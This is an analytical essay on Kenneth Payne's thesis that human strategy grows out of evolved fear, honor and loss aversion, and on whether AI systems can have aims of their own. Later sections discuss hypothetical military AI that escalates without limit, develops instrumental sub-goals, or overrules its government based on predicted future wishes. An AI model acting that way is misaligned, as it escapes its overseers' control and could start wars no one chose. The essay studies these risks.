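# Evolved motivation and emotion as the source of strategy, and whether machines lack them

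## What strategy, motivation and emotion mean here

Strategy is the use of force or threats to reach political aims against opponents who are making their own choices. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, argues that it grew out of ways of thinking and feeling that humans evolved through natural selection, including fear, the desire for honor and the ability to infer what others are thinking. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems did not evolve in this way, so scholars disagree about whether such systems can have aims of their own or can only pursue aims that people give them.

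### A dam and a canal

In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered Egypt $70 million toward the first stage of a high dam at Aswan, alongside a $200 million World Bank loan. Sorby (2002) explains in *The Great Powers and the Road Leading to the Suez Crisis* that the dam would generate electricity for new industry, which would employ part of a fast-growing population. In July 1956 the United States abruptly withdrew its offer, blaming the weakness of the Egyptian economy, and Britain followed. TIME magazine reported that President Gamal Abdel Nasser called the explanation lies and told the Americans "may you choke to death on your fury". On July 26 he told a crowd of tens of thousands in Alexandria that Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal Company, the Anglo-French firm that ran the canal.

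On a simple reading, an insult gave Nasser a new aim. He had wanted a dam, and now he also wanted to humble the powers that had snubbed him. In his notes to *Speech by President Nasser, Alexandria, July 26* (1956), the historian Cyrus Schayegh writes that Egyptians rejoiced less over a new way to pay for the dam than over seeing a former colonial subject give the orders.

Suppose a machine had been given the old aim of finding money for the dam. It would treat the American withdrawal as a gap in the budget and look for other lenders, a cheaper design or a new source of revenue. It might even seize the canal company for the tolls. But it would have no reason to prefer a plan that humiliated Britain to an equally profitable plan that did not.

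According to *What's the Context?* (2016), an essay on the British government's history blog, nationalization of the Suez Canal had clearly been in preparation for some time, and it offered Nasser revenue and a stronger position against his opponents at home as well as a way to show defiance. Raymond Hare, a former US ambassador to Egypt, recalled in an oral history from ADST, an American diplomatic association, that the withdrawal of funding for the Aswan Dam was "obviously a blow", but that Nasser had already had nationalization in mind. The insult may have determined the timing and tone of the seizure more than its aim. Either way, the seizure alone does not reveal which aim lay behind it, and the same difficulty arises with anything a machine does.

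Payne (2018) discusses "piqued prestige" in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal *Survival*, and argues that people often discover what they want, and how badly, only once the fighting has begun. An AI unmoved by prestige might respond differently from a person to the same provocation, and to serve its human masters it would have to track their wishes while they were still forming them. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, a New York ethics institute, Payne listed "What do I want, even?" among the strategic questions that machines struggle with.

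Payne is Professor of Strategy at King's College London and works on political psychology and strategic studies, according to the university's page *Professor Kenneth Payne*. *The Psychology of Strategy* (2015) was about the Vietnam War, *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) covered strategy from apes to AI, and *I, Warbot* (2021) was about future battlefields. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The earlier books came before any direct test of how such models behave in a crisis.

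### Aims, drives and emotions

Payne defines strategy as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends", which is broad enough to include chimpanzees, as the analyst T. Greer notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Psychology of Strategy & Strategy, Evolution, and War*. Adding the opponent's choices to the definition shows why it matters so much to understand what others are thinking. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne retells an exchange from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, wanted to invade Cuba. President Kennedy asked him what the Soviet leader would do in reply, and LeMay said he would do nothing. Payne thinks that answer failed at the most basic part of strategy, which is anticipating the opponent's response.

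A drive is a standing internal push toward some kind of outcome, such as safety, food or status. An emotion is a state, such as fear or anger, that shifts attention, judgment and readiness to act. Drives last longer than emotions. A politician may care about status for forty years and be angry for an afternoon. But while people are angry, they become more certain of their beliefs and decisions, so an angry leader and a sad one may read the same intelligence reports and judge a risk differently. Philosophers and psychologists dispute whether a state must be felt to count as an emotion. The definition here leaves that open, since an unfelt state could in principle affect decisions in all the ways fear does.

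Honor is the esteem of others, and status is one's rank among them. Both belong first to people, but people readily take an insult to their country as an insult to themselves, so states come to have honor too.

A final aim is pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental aim is pursued because it helps to reach another aim. In the economists' version, the Aswan dam was instrumental because it would generate electricity for industry, which would create jobs. But Nasser also called it "our new pyramid" in a remark to a British reporter that Sorby quotes, which suggests he valued it for more than its electricity. One project can serve several aims, and the person pursuing it may not have worked out which of them are final.

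### Fear, honor, interest and the trinity

The best-known list of motives for war comes from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC). In his account, Athenian envoys tell an assembly at Sparta that Athens keeps its empire out of fear, honor and interest, which they call three of the strongest motives. The envoys are defending their city, so the list is partly an excuse. It has lasted because each motive can lead to war without the others. Fear and honor are obviously rooted in human psychology. Interest, meaning material advantage, seems like something a machine could calculate, but only after someone has decided whose advantage counts and what they value.

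In *Proposed Course of Action*, a draft memo on Vietnam dated March 24, 1965 and reproduced by Hostos Community College, John McNaughton of the US Defense Department weighted American aims in the war: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep territory out of Chinese hands and 10 percent to give the South Vietnamese a freer life. Greer presents the figures as an example of esteem at work in strategy, and honor does seem to outweigh the other aims. But McNaughton added that humiliation would damage America's "reputation as a guarantor", and he worried about how other governments would judge its resolve in later crises. On that reasoning, honor is a means of deterring future enemies, and a purely calculating strategist with no pride could want it too. The memo doesn't show how much of the 70 percent was calculation and how much was wounded pride justified by calculation.

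In *On War*, published posthumously in 1832, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz described war as a trinity of passion, chance and reason. Passion is the hatred that makes people willing to fight, and he associated it mainly with the population. Chance is the uncertainty in which commanders and their armies work. Reason, which makes war an instrument of policy, belongs chiefly to government. Payne told the Carnegie Council that emotion and chance would remain in war even with AI, because humans would still wage it and suffer it, but he expected AI to change who, or what, makes the decisions. Clausewitz's scheme explains how reason fits the fighting to a policy, but not why a government wants what it wants. The motives Thucydides identified offer one answer.

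### Why a trait evolved and how it works

Biologists distinguish between why a trait evolved, its ultimate cause, and how it works in the moment, its proximate cause. The biologist Ernst Mayr made these terms standard in 1961. A person eats a ripe fig because it tastes sweet, which is the proximate cause, and need not know or care about the energy in it. The taste for sweetness spread because ancestors who had it took in more energy, which is the ultimate cause.

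The same goes for pride. When a president rages at an insult, his anger affects his attention and confidence, but he isn't working out how the insult will affect his descendants. A plausible evolutionary explanation is that people who let every insult pass lost standing, and with it allies and mates. This is a hypothesis about the distant past, and the anger is real even if the hypothesis is wrong.

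No AI system descends from ancestors that competed for status, so the evolutionary explanation does not apply to AI. An AI system might still contain something that works as fear or pride would, because some other process could have produced a similar mechanism. Payne calls emotions and motivations "distinctly biological adaptations", but he allows that a future AI with general intelligence might develop its own motivations, or that its designers might program in an imitation of human ones.

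### How a machine comes to pursue anything

In many AI systems, the push toward an outcome begins with a reward function, the rule that scores the system's behavior during training and so shapes what it tends to pursue. A program learning the board game Go might get one point for a win and none for a loss, and training strengthens the patterns of play that led to points. Payne calls this function "exogenous", meaning that people set it from outside the program. It is a separate question whether a trained system pursues the score itself or something that merely accompanied high scores in training.

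A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text, most of it written by humans, and is then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward function. RLHF therefore favors answers that people rate highly, which are not always true or wise.

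The game-playing programs in Payne's 2018 article had mastered Go and poker. The models in his 2026 study were trained on a vast amount of human writing, presumably including much about insults, revenge and war. His 2018 claims about machines need to be checked again for models trained on such writing.

### Four claims that often run together

Arguments about machines and strategy tend to slide between these:

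1. Evolved psychology shapes human strategy.
2. Human aims come from evolved psychology.
3. Machines lack evolved psychology.
4. Machines therefore cannot originate aims.

It is possible to accept that evolution shapes strategy and deny that it supplies the aims. People generally fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and Greer reports that Payne uses this tendency to explain Clausewitz's view that defense is stronger than attack. The tendency affects how stubbornly a government holds a province. It doesn't explain why the government wanted the province, which may have more to do with religion, law or a coal seam. (A determined evolutionist will reply that religion and the appetite for coal have evolved roots as well, and then the argument is about how long a causal chain can get before "comes from" stops meaning much.)

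The claim that machines lack evolved psychology is trivially true if it means only that natural selection did not build them. If it means that nothing in them serves the same functions as that psychology, it is a substantial claim that experiments can test.

Even if all of this holds, it does not follow that machines cannot originate aims, just as birds' use of feathers does not show that bats cannot fly. The conclusion also needs the premise that evolved psychology is the only possible source of aims, and facts about humans alone cannot establish that.

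### Four abilities

"Having aims of its own" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to any of four abilities, which the machine with the Aswan assignment can illustrate.

Choosing a means is the least demanding, as when the machine compares lenders and picks the cheapest. Forming an instrumental aim demands more. The machine concludes that it needs the canal tolls, then plans and bargains for the canal as a separate goal, though it would drop that goal if the money came from somewhere else.

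Revising a final aim means changing or abandoning something pursued for its own sake. If the dam is the machine's final aim, it would revise that aim if it stopped wanting the dam, not if it merely found that the dam interferes too much with something else it wants. Governments seem to revise final aims in long wars, when a territory that once seemed worth any sacrifice stops mattering to them. Originating an aim means adopting a final aim that nobody assigned and that does not merely serve an existing aim. The machine would do this if it came to want the humiliation of Britain for its own sake.

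Much of the worry about military AI applies even to systems with only the less demanding abilities. Payne discusses it as a principal-agent problem, the risk that someone acting for another does not do what the other wants. He says an AI could surprise its users because they specified their intention badly, or because it developed "subordinate motivations", meaning instrumental aims, while trying to carry that intention out. In either case, a machine could start a war without originating anything.

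Humans can also fail the strict definition of originating an aim. If Nasser wanted to humble the West because it would raise his standing among Arabs, and he already sought that standing, then his new aim was instrumental and he originated nothing that July. He meets the definition only if his wish for standing was not yet an aim but a drive from which a new final aim could form. That seems a fair description of many people, but the same reading should apply to machines. If Nasser's aim can be his own even though it grew out of an unchosen drive from evolution, then an unchosen push from training cannot by itself disqualify a machine's aim.

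## Payne's case that strategy comes from evolved psychology

In *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne places the origin of strategy in the long period of prehistory when people lived by hunting and gathering. He argues that fighting between groups favored larger groups, which needed members who could cooperate with people outside the family. People who could tell what others were thinking had an advantage in both fighting and cooperation. Language developed as part of the same strategic mind. Writing and advanced weapons came much later, and in his view they changed how people fight but not the kind of mind that decides to fight. Payne presented this argument to an Oxford audience before the book came out, in *Strategy Evolves from apes to Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

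### Raids and the advantage of numbers

Payne starts with chimpanzees, whose lineage split from that of humans about six million years ago. In the 1970s, at Gombe in Tanzania, one group of chimpanzees destroyed a neighboring group over several years. Chimpanzees seldom fight pitched battles. A patrol sneaks into a neighboring group's territory and attacks if it heavily outnumbers whoever it finds, by about ten to one in Payne's account. Otherwise it creeps away. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that this pattern arises because chimpanzees have to spread out to forage, so a patrol can often catch one alone.

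Hunter-gatherers also favor raids and ambushes, and Payne thinks they fought often enough for war to shape human evolution. He cites a Californian community from figures that Max Roser compiled at Oxford. In the 1840s it had 1,450 violent deaths a year per 100,000 people, while the worldwide rate of battle deaths in 2007 was 0.33. This compares one very violent community with a global average, and researchers still dispute how common war was in prehistory.

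For the value of numbers, Payne turns to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published a mathematical model of combat in 1916. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting on each side. Suppose all the fighters are equally good and anyone can attack anyone. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its enemies:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Here k is the rate at which one fighter puts enemies out of action. Dividing the first equation by the second gives A dA = B dB, so A² − B² stays constant. If 20 fighters meet 10, that constant is 400 − 100 = 300, and when the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side still has √300 fighters, or about 17. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a group's strength grows with the square of its numbers. His linear law applies if the fighters pair off in duels instead. The two sides then lose fighters at the same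 rate, and the 20 finish with 10.

| Numbers | Larger side's losses in a free-for-all | Larger side's losses in duels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 2.7 (13%) | 10 (50%) |
| 40 against 10 | 1.3 (3%) | 10 (25%) |
| 10 against 1 | 0.05 (0.5%) | 1 (10%) |

Ten against one is roughly the ratio in a chimpanzee raid, and at those odds the attackers run almost no risk in a free-for-all. Payne calls the laws an abstraction and does not expect real fights to match them closely, but they do fit some animal behavior. In *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, Wilson, Britton and Franks used experiments with recorded calls and found that a model based on the square law predicted when chimpanzees were willing to enter a contest. A tendency to attack only when the odds are heavily in their favor would be enough to produce this behavior without any calculation, and that tendency could have evolved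 by natural selection.

### Holding a coalition together

If numbers matter this much, groups should grow. Among primates, species with a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain) tend to live in larger groups. The psychologist Robin Dunbar extended that relationship to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 150, though people would have spent most days in a band of about 50, mostly relatives. Payne wanted to know what the larger groups were for. "My answer is the threat of war," he writes, in a passage Greer quotes in The Strategy Bridge.

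Larger groups have a problem with slackers, as Lanchester's arithmetic shows. When 20 fight 10, each of the 20 has about a 13 percent chance of falling. If one man hides behind a tree, his risk drops to zero, while the risk to each of the other 19 rises only to about 15 percent. Each man faces the same temptation, and if enough give in, the band loses. Economists call this free riding. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

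The biologist Robert Trivers's reciprocal altruism is one standard account of cooperation among non-relatives: I help you now because you may help me later. Cheats can exploit this arrangement. Payne adds an argument, which he credits to Samuel Bowles and Peter Turchin, that frequent war destroys groups that tolerate slackers, so the groups that survive are those whose members cooperate and monitor one another. As evidence he cites experiments in which strangers play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Many cooperate, though they have no reputation to protect and betrayal is the best move according to game theory. Even actual prisoners cooperate more than the theory would suggest.

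Greer doubts this part of the argument. Payne points out in the book that fighters are safer in a large group. Greer notes that this explains why someone would want to belong to the group, but not why he would take risks for people who share few of his genes. The argument from Bowles and Turchin does supply a mechanism, but the experiments support it only weakly, because trade, shared childcare or upbringing could also have made people cooperative with strangers.

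A review article, *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers*, examines a different possibility, that humans are by nature as cautious in a fight as chimpanzees and that self-sacrifice comes from cultural systems of reward, punishment and coercion. On this view, the man avoids hiding behind the tree because the others would shame or beat him for it. The article treats this as a reasonable starting point. Nobody knows, according to the article, whether humans have specific psychological adaptations for war. If this view is right, Payne's large coalitions depended on culture much earlier than he proposes.

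### Reading other minds

Payne's interest in the subject began with *Chimpanzee Politics*, Frans de Waal's account of struggles for dominance in a chimpanzee colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands. De Waal concluded that chimpanzees think strategically, but largely by instinct. Payne thinks this exaggerates the difference between chimpanzees and humans, because chimpanzees have some grasp of what others intend and humans do much of their strategic thinking without being aware of it.

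In a 2014 experiment that complicates the comparison, two chimpanzees sat back to back and each made a choice that the other could not see. One won if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. The chimpanzees came very close to the mathematically best way of playing, and they adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards. Humans did worse. Payne explains that the chimpanzees simply followed the rewards, while the humans kept trying to outguess each other. That guessing relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts, feelings and intentions to others, which was a handicap in such a simple game.

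Theory of mind becomes more useful when there are allies to win over and enemies to fool. Aaron Cross, a US Army major who reviewed Payne's book for *Air and Space Power Journal*, reports that Payne identifies two basic ways for a group to win, mass and deception, and that theory of mind helps with both. People need it to judge who will stand by them, and to know what the enemy expects so that they can do something else.

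Lanchester's law shows how much deception can help the weaker side. Ten fighters who meet 20 in the open will lose. But if they trick the 20 into splitting up and catch them in four separate parties of five, the result is a draw, because 10² − 4 × 5² = 0. If they catch them in five parties of four, the ten win with about four left. Payne says strategy gets really interesting when one side is weak, since that side has to make up for its smaller numbers by means such as surprise, fortification or maneuver.

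### Language, writing and weapons

Payne argues that a "cognitive explosion" about 100,000 years ago gave humans language, rich social lives, self-reflection, empathy and the ability to make tools. People could then discuss an imagined future and agree on a plan for it. He counts this as the first of only two revolutions in strategy, with AI as the second.

Culture then built on the psychology that people already had. Greek hoplites, heavily armed infantry in close formation, fought more or less man to man, so their battles were closer to Lanchester's linear law than to his square law, which gives a larger army a greater advantage. Later weapons made numbers a much poorer guide to military power. A single bomber did to Hiroshima what had taken hundreds to do to Tokyo. According to Cross, Payne thinks writing mattered more than any weapon because it let people store and share strategic reasoning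 outside their own heads. People who read Thucydides still had the same kind of brain as people who had never seen writing.

### Fear, honor and status in Vietnam

*The Psychology of Strategy* examines this inherited psychology in the administrations of Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon. Fear enters strategy most directly through threats, which work by frightening someone. Johnson's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, treated the Vietnam War as bargaining. He expected measured increases in force to show a rational enemy that holding out would only bring more, but the North Vietnamese held out anyway. In *Behavioural Strategy*, Payne (2015) presents the war as a practical test of rational-actor theory, and he thinks the theory failed. It assumes that people choose by weighing advantages and disadvantages consistently.

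The way fear works may be one reason gradual bombing failed to stop North Vietnam. *The Psychology of Strategy*, Warren's review of Payne's book, describes Payne's use of a 1958 experiment in which the neuroscientist Joseph Brady gave monkeys repeated electric shocks. Monkeys that could delay the shocks by pulling a lever died of stomach ulcers, while monkeys with no control survived. Payne also discusses studies that contradict Brady's. Warren concludes that gradual escalation gives people time to get used to bombing. Generalizing from caged monkeys to North Vietnam is a stretch, however, and a plainer explanation is that its leaders may have wanted to unite the country more than Washington wanted to stop them.

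Payne gives honor a different role. "There is no interest without identity," he writes, and he argues that people who share an identity have to defend its honor if the group is to survive. Honor gives them a reason to fight for strangers in their nation. He suggests that when honor is the goal, display and respect for rules also become part of strategy, and armies may keep to customs that make them less effective. Greer finds the idea promising but asks why Greek norms of honor restrained Athens and Sparta for the first ten years of their war and had so little effect later.

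In *The Psychology of Strategy*, Payne argues that a "prickly concern for social esteem", often personal, drove much of the decision-making in the Vietnam War. He describes a fuming Nixon telephoning his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at least ten times after a leak to the *New York Times*. Official papers reflected the same concern. According to the commentary in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)*, "humiliation" or an equivalent appeared in countless memoranda in the spring and summer of 1965.

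The fullest statement is McNaughton's memo of March 1965, which assigned 70 percent of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat. In the text that Hostos Community College reproduces, he also wrote that the United States must come out of the war as a "good doctor", having kept its promises, "gotten bloodied, and hurt the enemy very badly". A doctor can lose a patient and keep his reputation if people believe he did all he could. By this reasoning, American casualties had some value even in a losing war, because they would show allies and enemies that Washington had accepted losses for its commitments. McNaughton also listed ways to limit the damage if the effort failed, including telling the world that South Vietnam had been a uniquely hopeless case. Like the percentages, these passages are better evidence for Payne's claim that esteem mattered than for his claim that emotion was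 behind it.

Fear of humiliation could also be a reason not to escalate. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned in the summer of 1965 that after deeper involvement the United States could not stop without humiliation, and that humiliation was more likely than success. He and McNaughton both wanted to protect American prestige but disagreed about what would harm it.

Warren asks why, if the war was so personal for Johnson, Nixon became just as invested in it. Part of Payne's answer would be that people treat their country's honor as their own, so a new president would also take the war personally. In *Shame and Humiliation*, a separate study of presidential decisions on Vietnam, Steinberg emphasizes personality. She argues that Johnson bombed partly because he feared the humiliation of doing nothing, and that Nixon escalated in Cambodia partly because of low self-esteem. Dwight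 Eisenhower, whom she considers psychologically secure, was able to analyze the problem in Indochina carefully. If she is right, a drive for status that all humans share explains less than it seems to, because it does not affect all leaders equally.

### Loss aversion and the strength of defense

Payne takes his most precise psychological tool from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Prospect Theory* (1979) proposed that people judge a risky choice by gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by the total wealth they would end up with.

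A value function describes how good or bad each gain or loss feels. It flattens as gains and losses grow. For example, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observe that the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,100 and $1,200. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, so losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases, which is called loss aversion.

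A made-up value function illustrates the consequences. In it, a gain is worth the square root of its size in dollars, and a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

- **A choice between gains.** A sure $100 is worth 10. An even chance of $200 is worth half of 14.1, or about 7. The person takes the sure money.
- **A choice between losses.** A sure loss of $100 is worth −20. An even chance of losing $200 is worth half of −28.3, or about −14. The person gambles.
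- **A mixed bet.** On the toss of a coin the person wins $150 or loses $100. The bet gains $25 on average, but its value is half of 12.2 minus half of 20, or about −4. The person refuses.

In each of the first two choices, the options are equal on average, but the person avoids risk with gains and takes it with losses. This pattern also makes framing effects possible, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses.

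Payne (2016), in *On the psychology of defence*, uses how people respond to losses and gains to explain Clausewitz's claim that defense is stronger than attack. Defenders face a loss, so they will take great risks to hold what they have. Attackers pursue a gain and grow more reluctant to gamble as they advance, especially once they have what they first came for. Payne suggests the bias evolved because, for people living close to starvation, losing a food supply could be fatal, and so could staking everything on the chance of getting more.

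Payne adds that chimpanzees attack only when the odds are overwhelming. But Lanchester's law already accounts for that, since a calculating attacker with no special dislike of losses would also wait until it had a ten-to-one advantage.

Payne admits that attackers often win, and that terrain, technology and numbers make it hard to isolate the effect of psychology in real battles. It can be hard to say who is attacking, because attacks run out of strength and defenders counterattack. *Righteous Resistance* (2025), an article in *War in History*, offers a rival reading of Clausewitz. It holds that he never proved defense to be inherently stronger, and that his arguments make its merits depend largely on the defender's political circumstances. If so, an unpopular government might gain little from defending, however much its leaders hate to lose.

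The reference point is a bigger problem for Payne. Loss aversion makes people stubborn when they feel they are losing, whether or not they are the defenders. Payne himself says that the Americans in Vietnam would not walk away from what they had already spent. They escalated to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, but they were not fighting over their own territory.

Probability matters as well. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found that people give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little. This produces four patterns:

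| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Avoid risk | Seek risk |
| Loss | Seek risk | Avoid risk |

Payne's pattern of a cautious attacker and a daring defender applies when the gain or loss at stake is likely. An attacker with a small chance of a spectacular victory should instead be tempted to gamble, and a defender facing only a small chance of disaster should be careful. Loss aversion therefore supports Clausewitz only in some wars, depending on what each side thinks it already has and how likely it thinks each outcome is.

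### Nuclear weapons and the Cuban crisis

In a chapter titled "Nuclear Weapons Are Not Psychologically Revolutionary", Payne argues that even the nuclear bomb, the weapon most likely to have fundamentally changed strategy, did not do so. The American strategist Bernard Brodie, by contrast, reportedly said when he heard about the bomb that everything he had written was obsolete.

Payne's main opponent is the political scientist Robert Jervis. A state can protect itself by denial (stopping an attack from succeeding) or by punishment (making the attacker suffer for it). Jervis argued that nuclear weapons work by punishment. Once both sides have weapons that would survive a first strike, the loser of even a limited war could destroy the winner. Neither side can be sure a small war will stay small, so both have to avoid even minor provocations, and war between them becomes very unlikely.

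Payne replies that denial and punishment both existed before 1945 and continued afterward. Nuclear powers still practice denial by hiding and hardening their weapons, and the threat of retaliation is older than nuclear weapons. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a nuclear war could have a winner if one side was more willing to escalate than the other. More important for Payne, leaders still faced the old psychological problems of making threats believable, guessing how an opponent would react and avoiding misreading signals.

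In the 1950s and 1960s, some American theorists hoped to manage these problems with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Payne says their approach required leaders to understand the stakes fully and to control what their own side did. He uses the Cuban missile crisis to show that real leaders fell far short of both.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade. Nearly two weeks after the discovery, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

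Payne thinks the Cuban missile crisis arose because Khrushchev misjudged the consequences of his actions. He considers Kennedy deliberate and calculating, but not rational in the game theorists' sense. Recordings of the president's advisers show that they were confused, afraid and unsure how to proceed, and Payne thinks their emotions may have helped them. Each leader also had to work out what the other wanted and could accept, an ability Payne traces to prehistoric coalitions.

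The crisis is good evidence that frightened people with ordinary human minds made the decisions, but weaker evidence that fear led them to compromise, because a calm strategist who valued survival would also have had reason to do so. Prospect theory doesn't settle the question either, since it implies that a leader who thinks he is already losing should be inclined to gamble, while one who focuses on a small chance of annihilation should hold back.

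Jervis could accept nearly all of this. He was a leading theorist of psychology in foreign policy, as Payne acknowledges, and Payne grants that the bomb made leaders more cautious. They differ mostly over what counts as a revolution. Brian Hill, a US Air Force captain who reviewed Payne's book, notes that Payne sets a high standard, reserving the word for a change in the psychological foundations of war. No weapon could meet that standard while humans decided when to use it. Payne's conclusion about nuclear weapons therefore follows largely from his definition, and the Cuban crisis illustrates that conclusion more than it tests it.

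### What reviewers accepted and doubted

Cross found the evolutionary chapters convincing. Greer thought that even readers with no patience for evolutionary psychology would struggle to dismiss the larger framework, because people use their psychology, wherever it comes from, to make every decision about war and peace. The historian Ryan Shaffer, who reviewed Payne's book for *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2019, valued its questions but called it "highly speculative" and warned that readers who wanted empirical research would be disappointed.

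Greer mainly objects that Payne rejects rationalist models of war without offering a testable model in their place. On his blog, The Scholar's Stage, Greer writes that the two books "prove precious little", though he is very sympathetic to the approach and thinks they open up useful research. Payne had conceded much of this in advance. He acknowledges difficulties that "stymie our ability to robustly establish the way in which psychology shapes strategy", and in 2015 he said he was looking for a pattern in strategic behavior, "or even a tendency". That is a fair defense of a modest claim, but even a claim about a tendency has to rule out some behavior. Loss aversion can explain a leader who gambles as easily as one who holds back, unless someone establishes beforehand what the leader regarded as a loss.

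Reviewers also objected to how Western the evidence is. The historical part of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* rests on ancient Greece, Clausewitz's Europe and the Cold War. Cross considers it the weakest part of the book and says Payne admits as much. Greer makes a similar point about the psychology, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's warning that researchers have compared too few populations to tell innate tendencies from the products of centuries of culture. He also mentions work by Henrich and colleagues suggesting that overconfidence, one of Payne's main examples of bias, takes a different form in East Asia than in the West.

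Payne could accept that finding and still argue that strategy depends on psychology. He would find it harder to argue that this psychology is mainly a product of evolution, since a bias that varies between cultures may be learned. Greer would like researchers to run the same experiments in many societies and find out which tendencies are universal before using them to interpret the history of war.

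## The case that machines have no aims of their own

If Payne is roughly right that human strategy depends on fear, pride and guesses about other minds, it matters what an AI system has in their place. In 2018, his answer was a reward function that people had written. Other scholars have reached similar conclusions from economics, neuroscience and robotics, but their claims differ. Some argue that today's machines happen to lack drives, others that a machine without a living body could never have them, and others only that people have to supply the values a machine works toward. Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

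### Directed and autonomous machines

In his 2018 article in *Survival*, Payne asks whether an intelligent system is directed or autonomous "at the motivational level". This differs from the usual question about military robots, which is how much they do without a human operator. A guided missile may choose its own path, and even its own target within limits that people set, but it is still directed in Payne's sense because somebody else decided what it is for. Even a closely supervised sentry is autonomous in this sense, since he has his own reasons for being there and may act on them.

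Payne considers AI directed because of how it differs from an animal. An AI system has no body to look after and no intensely social life, and its emotions and motivations, if it has any, did not evolve. It faithfully tries to maximize a reward function that came from outside.

The argument is strongest for the Go programs Payne had in mind. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge also wants to sleep, to stay alive and to be respected by the man next to him, and these wants can conflict with the order. A Go program has no other motive that competes with winning. It can find moves that no human would consider, and Payne expects military AI to be just as surprising, but the program cannot decide that something else is more worth doing than playing Go.

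Payne allows that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can handle the full range of tasks people can, might develop motivations or receive a copy of human ones. But he writes that "none of that is a given", because he regards emotions and motivations as biological adaptations. His book from the same year puts more weight on the differences between humans and machines. According to Cross's review, Payne expects an AGI to lack the human survival instinct and to have no need to behave socially. In 2021 he told the Carnegie Council that an AGI with motivations of its own was a very long way off.

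These statements describe the machines of the time and make a forecast about later ones, but they don't prove that machines cannot have motives. Payne left open the possibility that an AGI would develop some, which would be impossible if motives were biological by definition.

### When the principal has a change of heart

In the ordinary principal-agent problem, the agent has interests of his own. An ambassador may want a promotion, or a general may want to protect his service's budget. Payne's machine can fail its principal without having any interests, by continuing to pursue the aim it was given after the principal has come to want something else.

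Piqued prestige is his example of how this happens. Suppose a government orders an AI system to keep a shipping lane open at the lowest cost in lives and money. A rival navy fishes one of the government's underwater drones out of the sea and puts it on show in its capital. Nobody is hurt, the drone was cheap and the lane is still open. An AI following its instructions would write off the drone and carry on. The government, which a week earlier might have traded the drone for a quiet month, now wants it back with an apology and will risk a good deal to get them. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. (China did once pick up an American underwater vehicle near its coast and soon gave it back. Payne told the Carnegie Council that nobody knows whether keeping one would be an act of war.)

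Payne asks whether such a system should serve the wishes people had at the outset, the wishes they have now, or the wishes it expects them to have later. A system serving their original wishes would ignore the insult, while one serving their present wishes may strike back before anyone can reconsider. A system serving their future wishes might do nothing because it predicts that the anger will fade in a month. That could well be wise, but the machine would be overruling a government based on a prediction of how the government will feel. Payne thinks the choice among these policies could change whom an AI attacks and how.

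He doesn't assume that the proud response is better. Where human motives lead to bad decisions, he thinks a machine might do better without them. But pride also helps determine what the government wants, so a machine that filters it out may be changing the aim it was supposed to serve.

People manage other people partly by imagining how they think. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne compares military AI to mission command, the army practice of leaving decisions to whoever is closest to the action. A commander can usually guess how a trusted subordinate will behave. He has much less basis for guessing what a machine will do, and his instructions may contain biases and assumptions he has never noticed, so Payne describes the problem as "on steroids". One remedy is to make the machine check back often, but this slows it down, and speed is one of the main reasons for using a machine.

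Payne also worries that AI systems do not readily accept a result as good enough. People often satisfice, or stop once an outcome is acceptable. Payne writes that Clausewitz first thought war would tend toward unlimited violence, and later saw that limited means and purposes restrain real wars. An AI ordered to restore its country's credibility to a preset standard might keep escalating until it reached it.

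Part of this trouble comes from the order itself rather than from the absence of human motives. A reward function that penalizes deaths and spending gives even a relentless maximizer reasons to stop, and a proud human given the same order could easily go too far. Payne's shipping lane example is stronger, because no wording chosen in advance would have helped when the government did not yet know what it would want.

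Payne also argues that AI should help attackers more than defenders, because it lacks the attachment that makes human defenders fight hard for what they already hold. Its speed would also help attackers. But he inferred this lack of attachment from how machines come into being, without testing any. A language model might have picked up the same attachment from human writing, and experiments can check whether it has.

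### Tactics and strategy in *I, Warbot*

*I, Warbot* rates machines highly as tacticians but poorly as strategists. Payne illustrated the difference to the Carnegie Council with the match in which AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of its moves surprised Lee, and onlookers talked about the program's intuition. Payne attributes the move to search, in which the program narrowed the possibilities and then calculated further ahead than Lee could. He calls Go a "toy universe", large but without the real world's messiness, and thinks that flying a fighter aircraft is a similar kind of problem.

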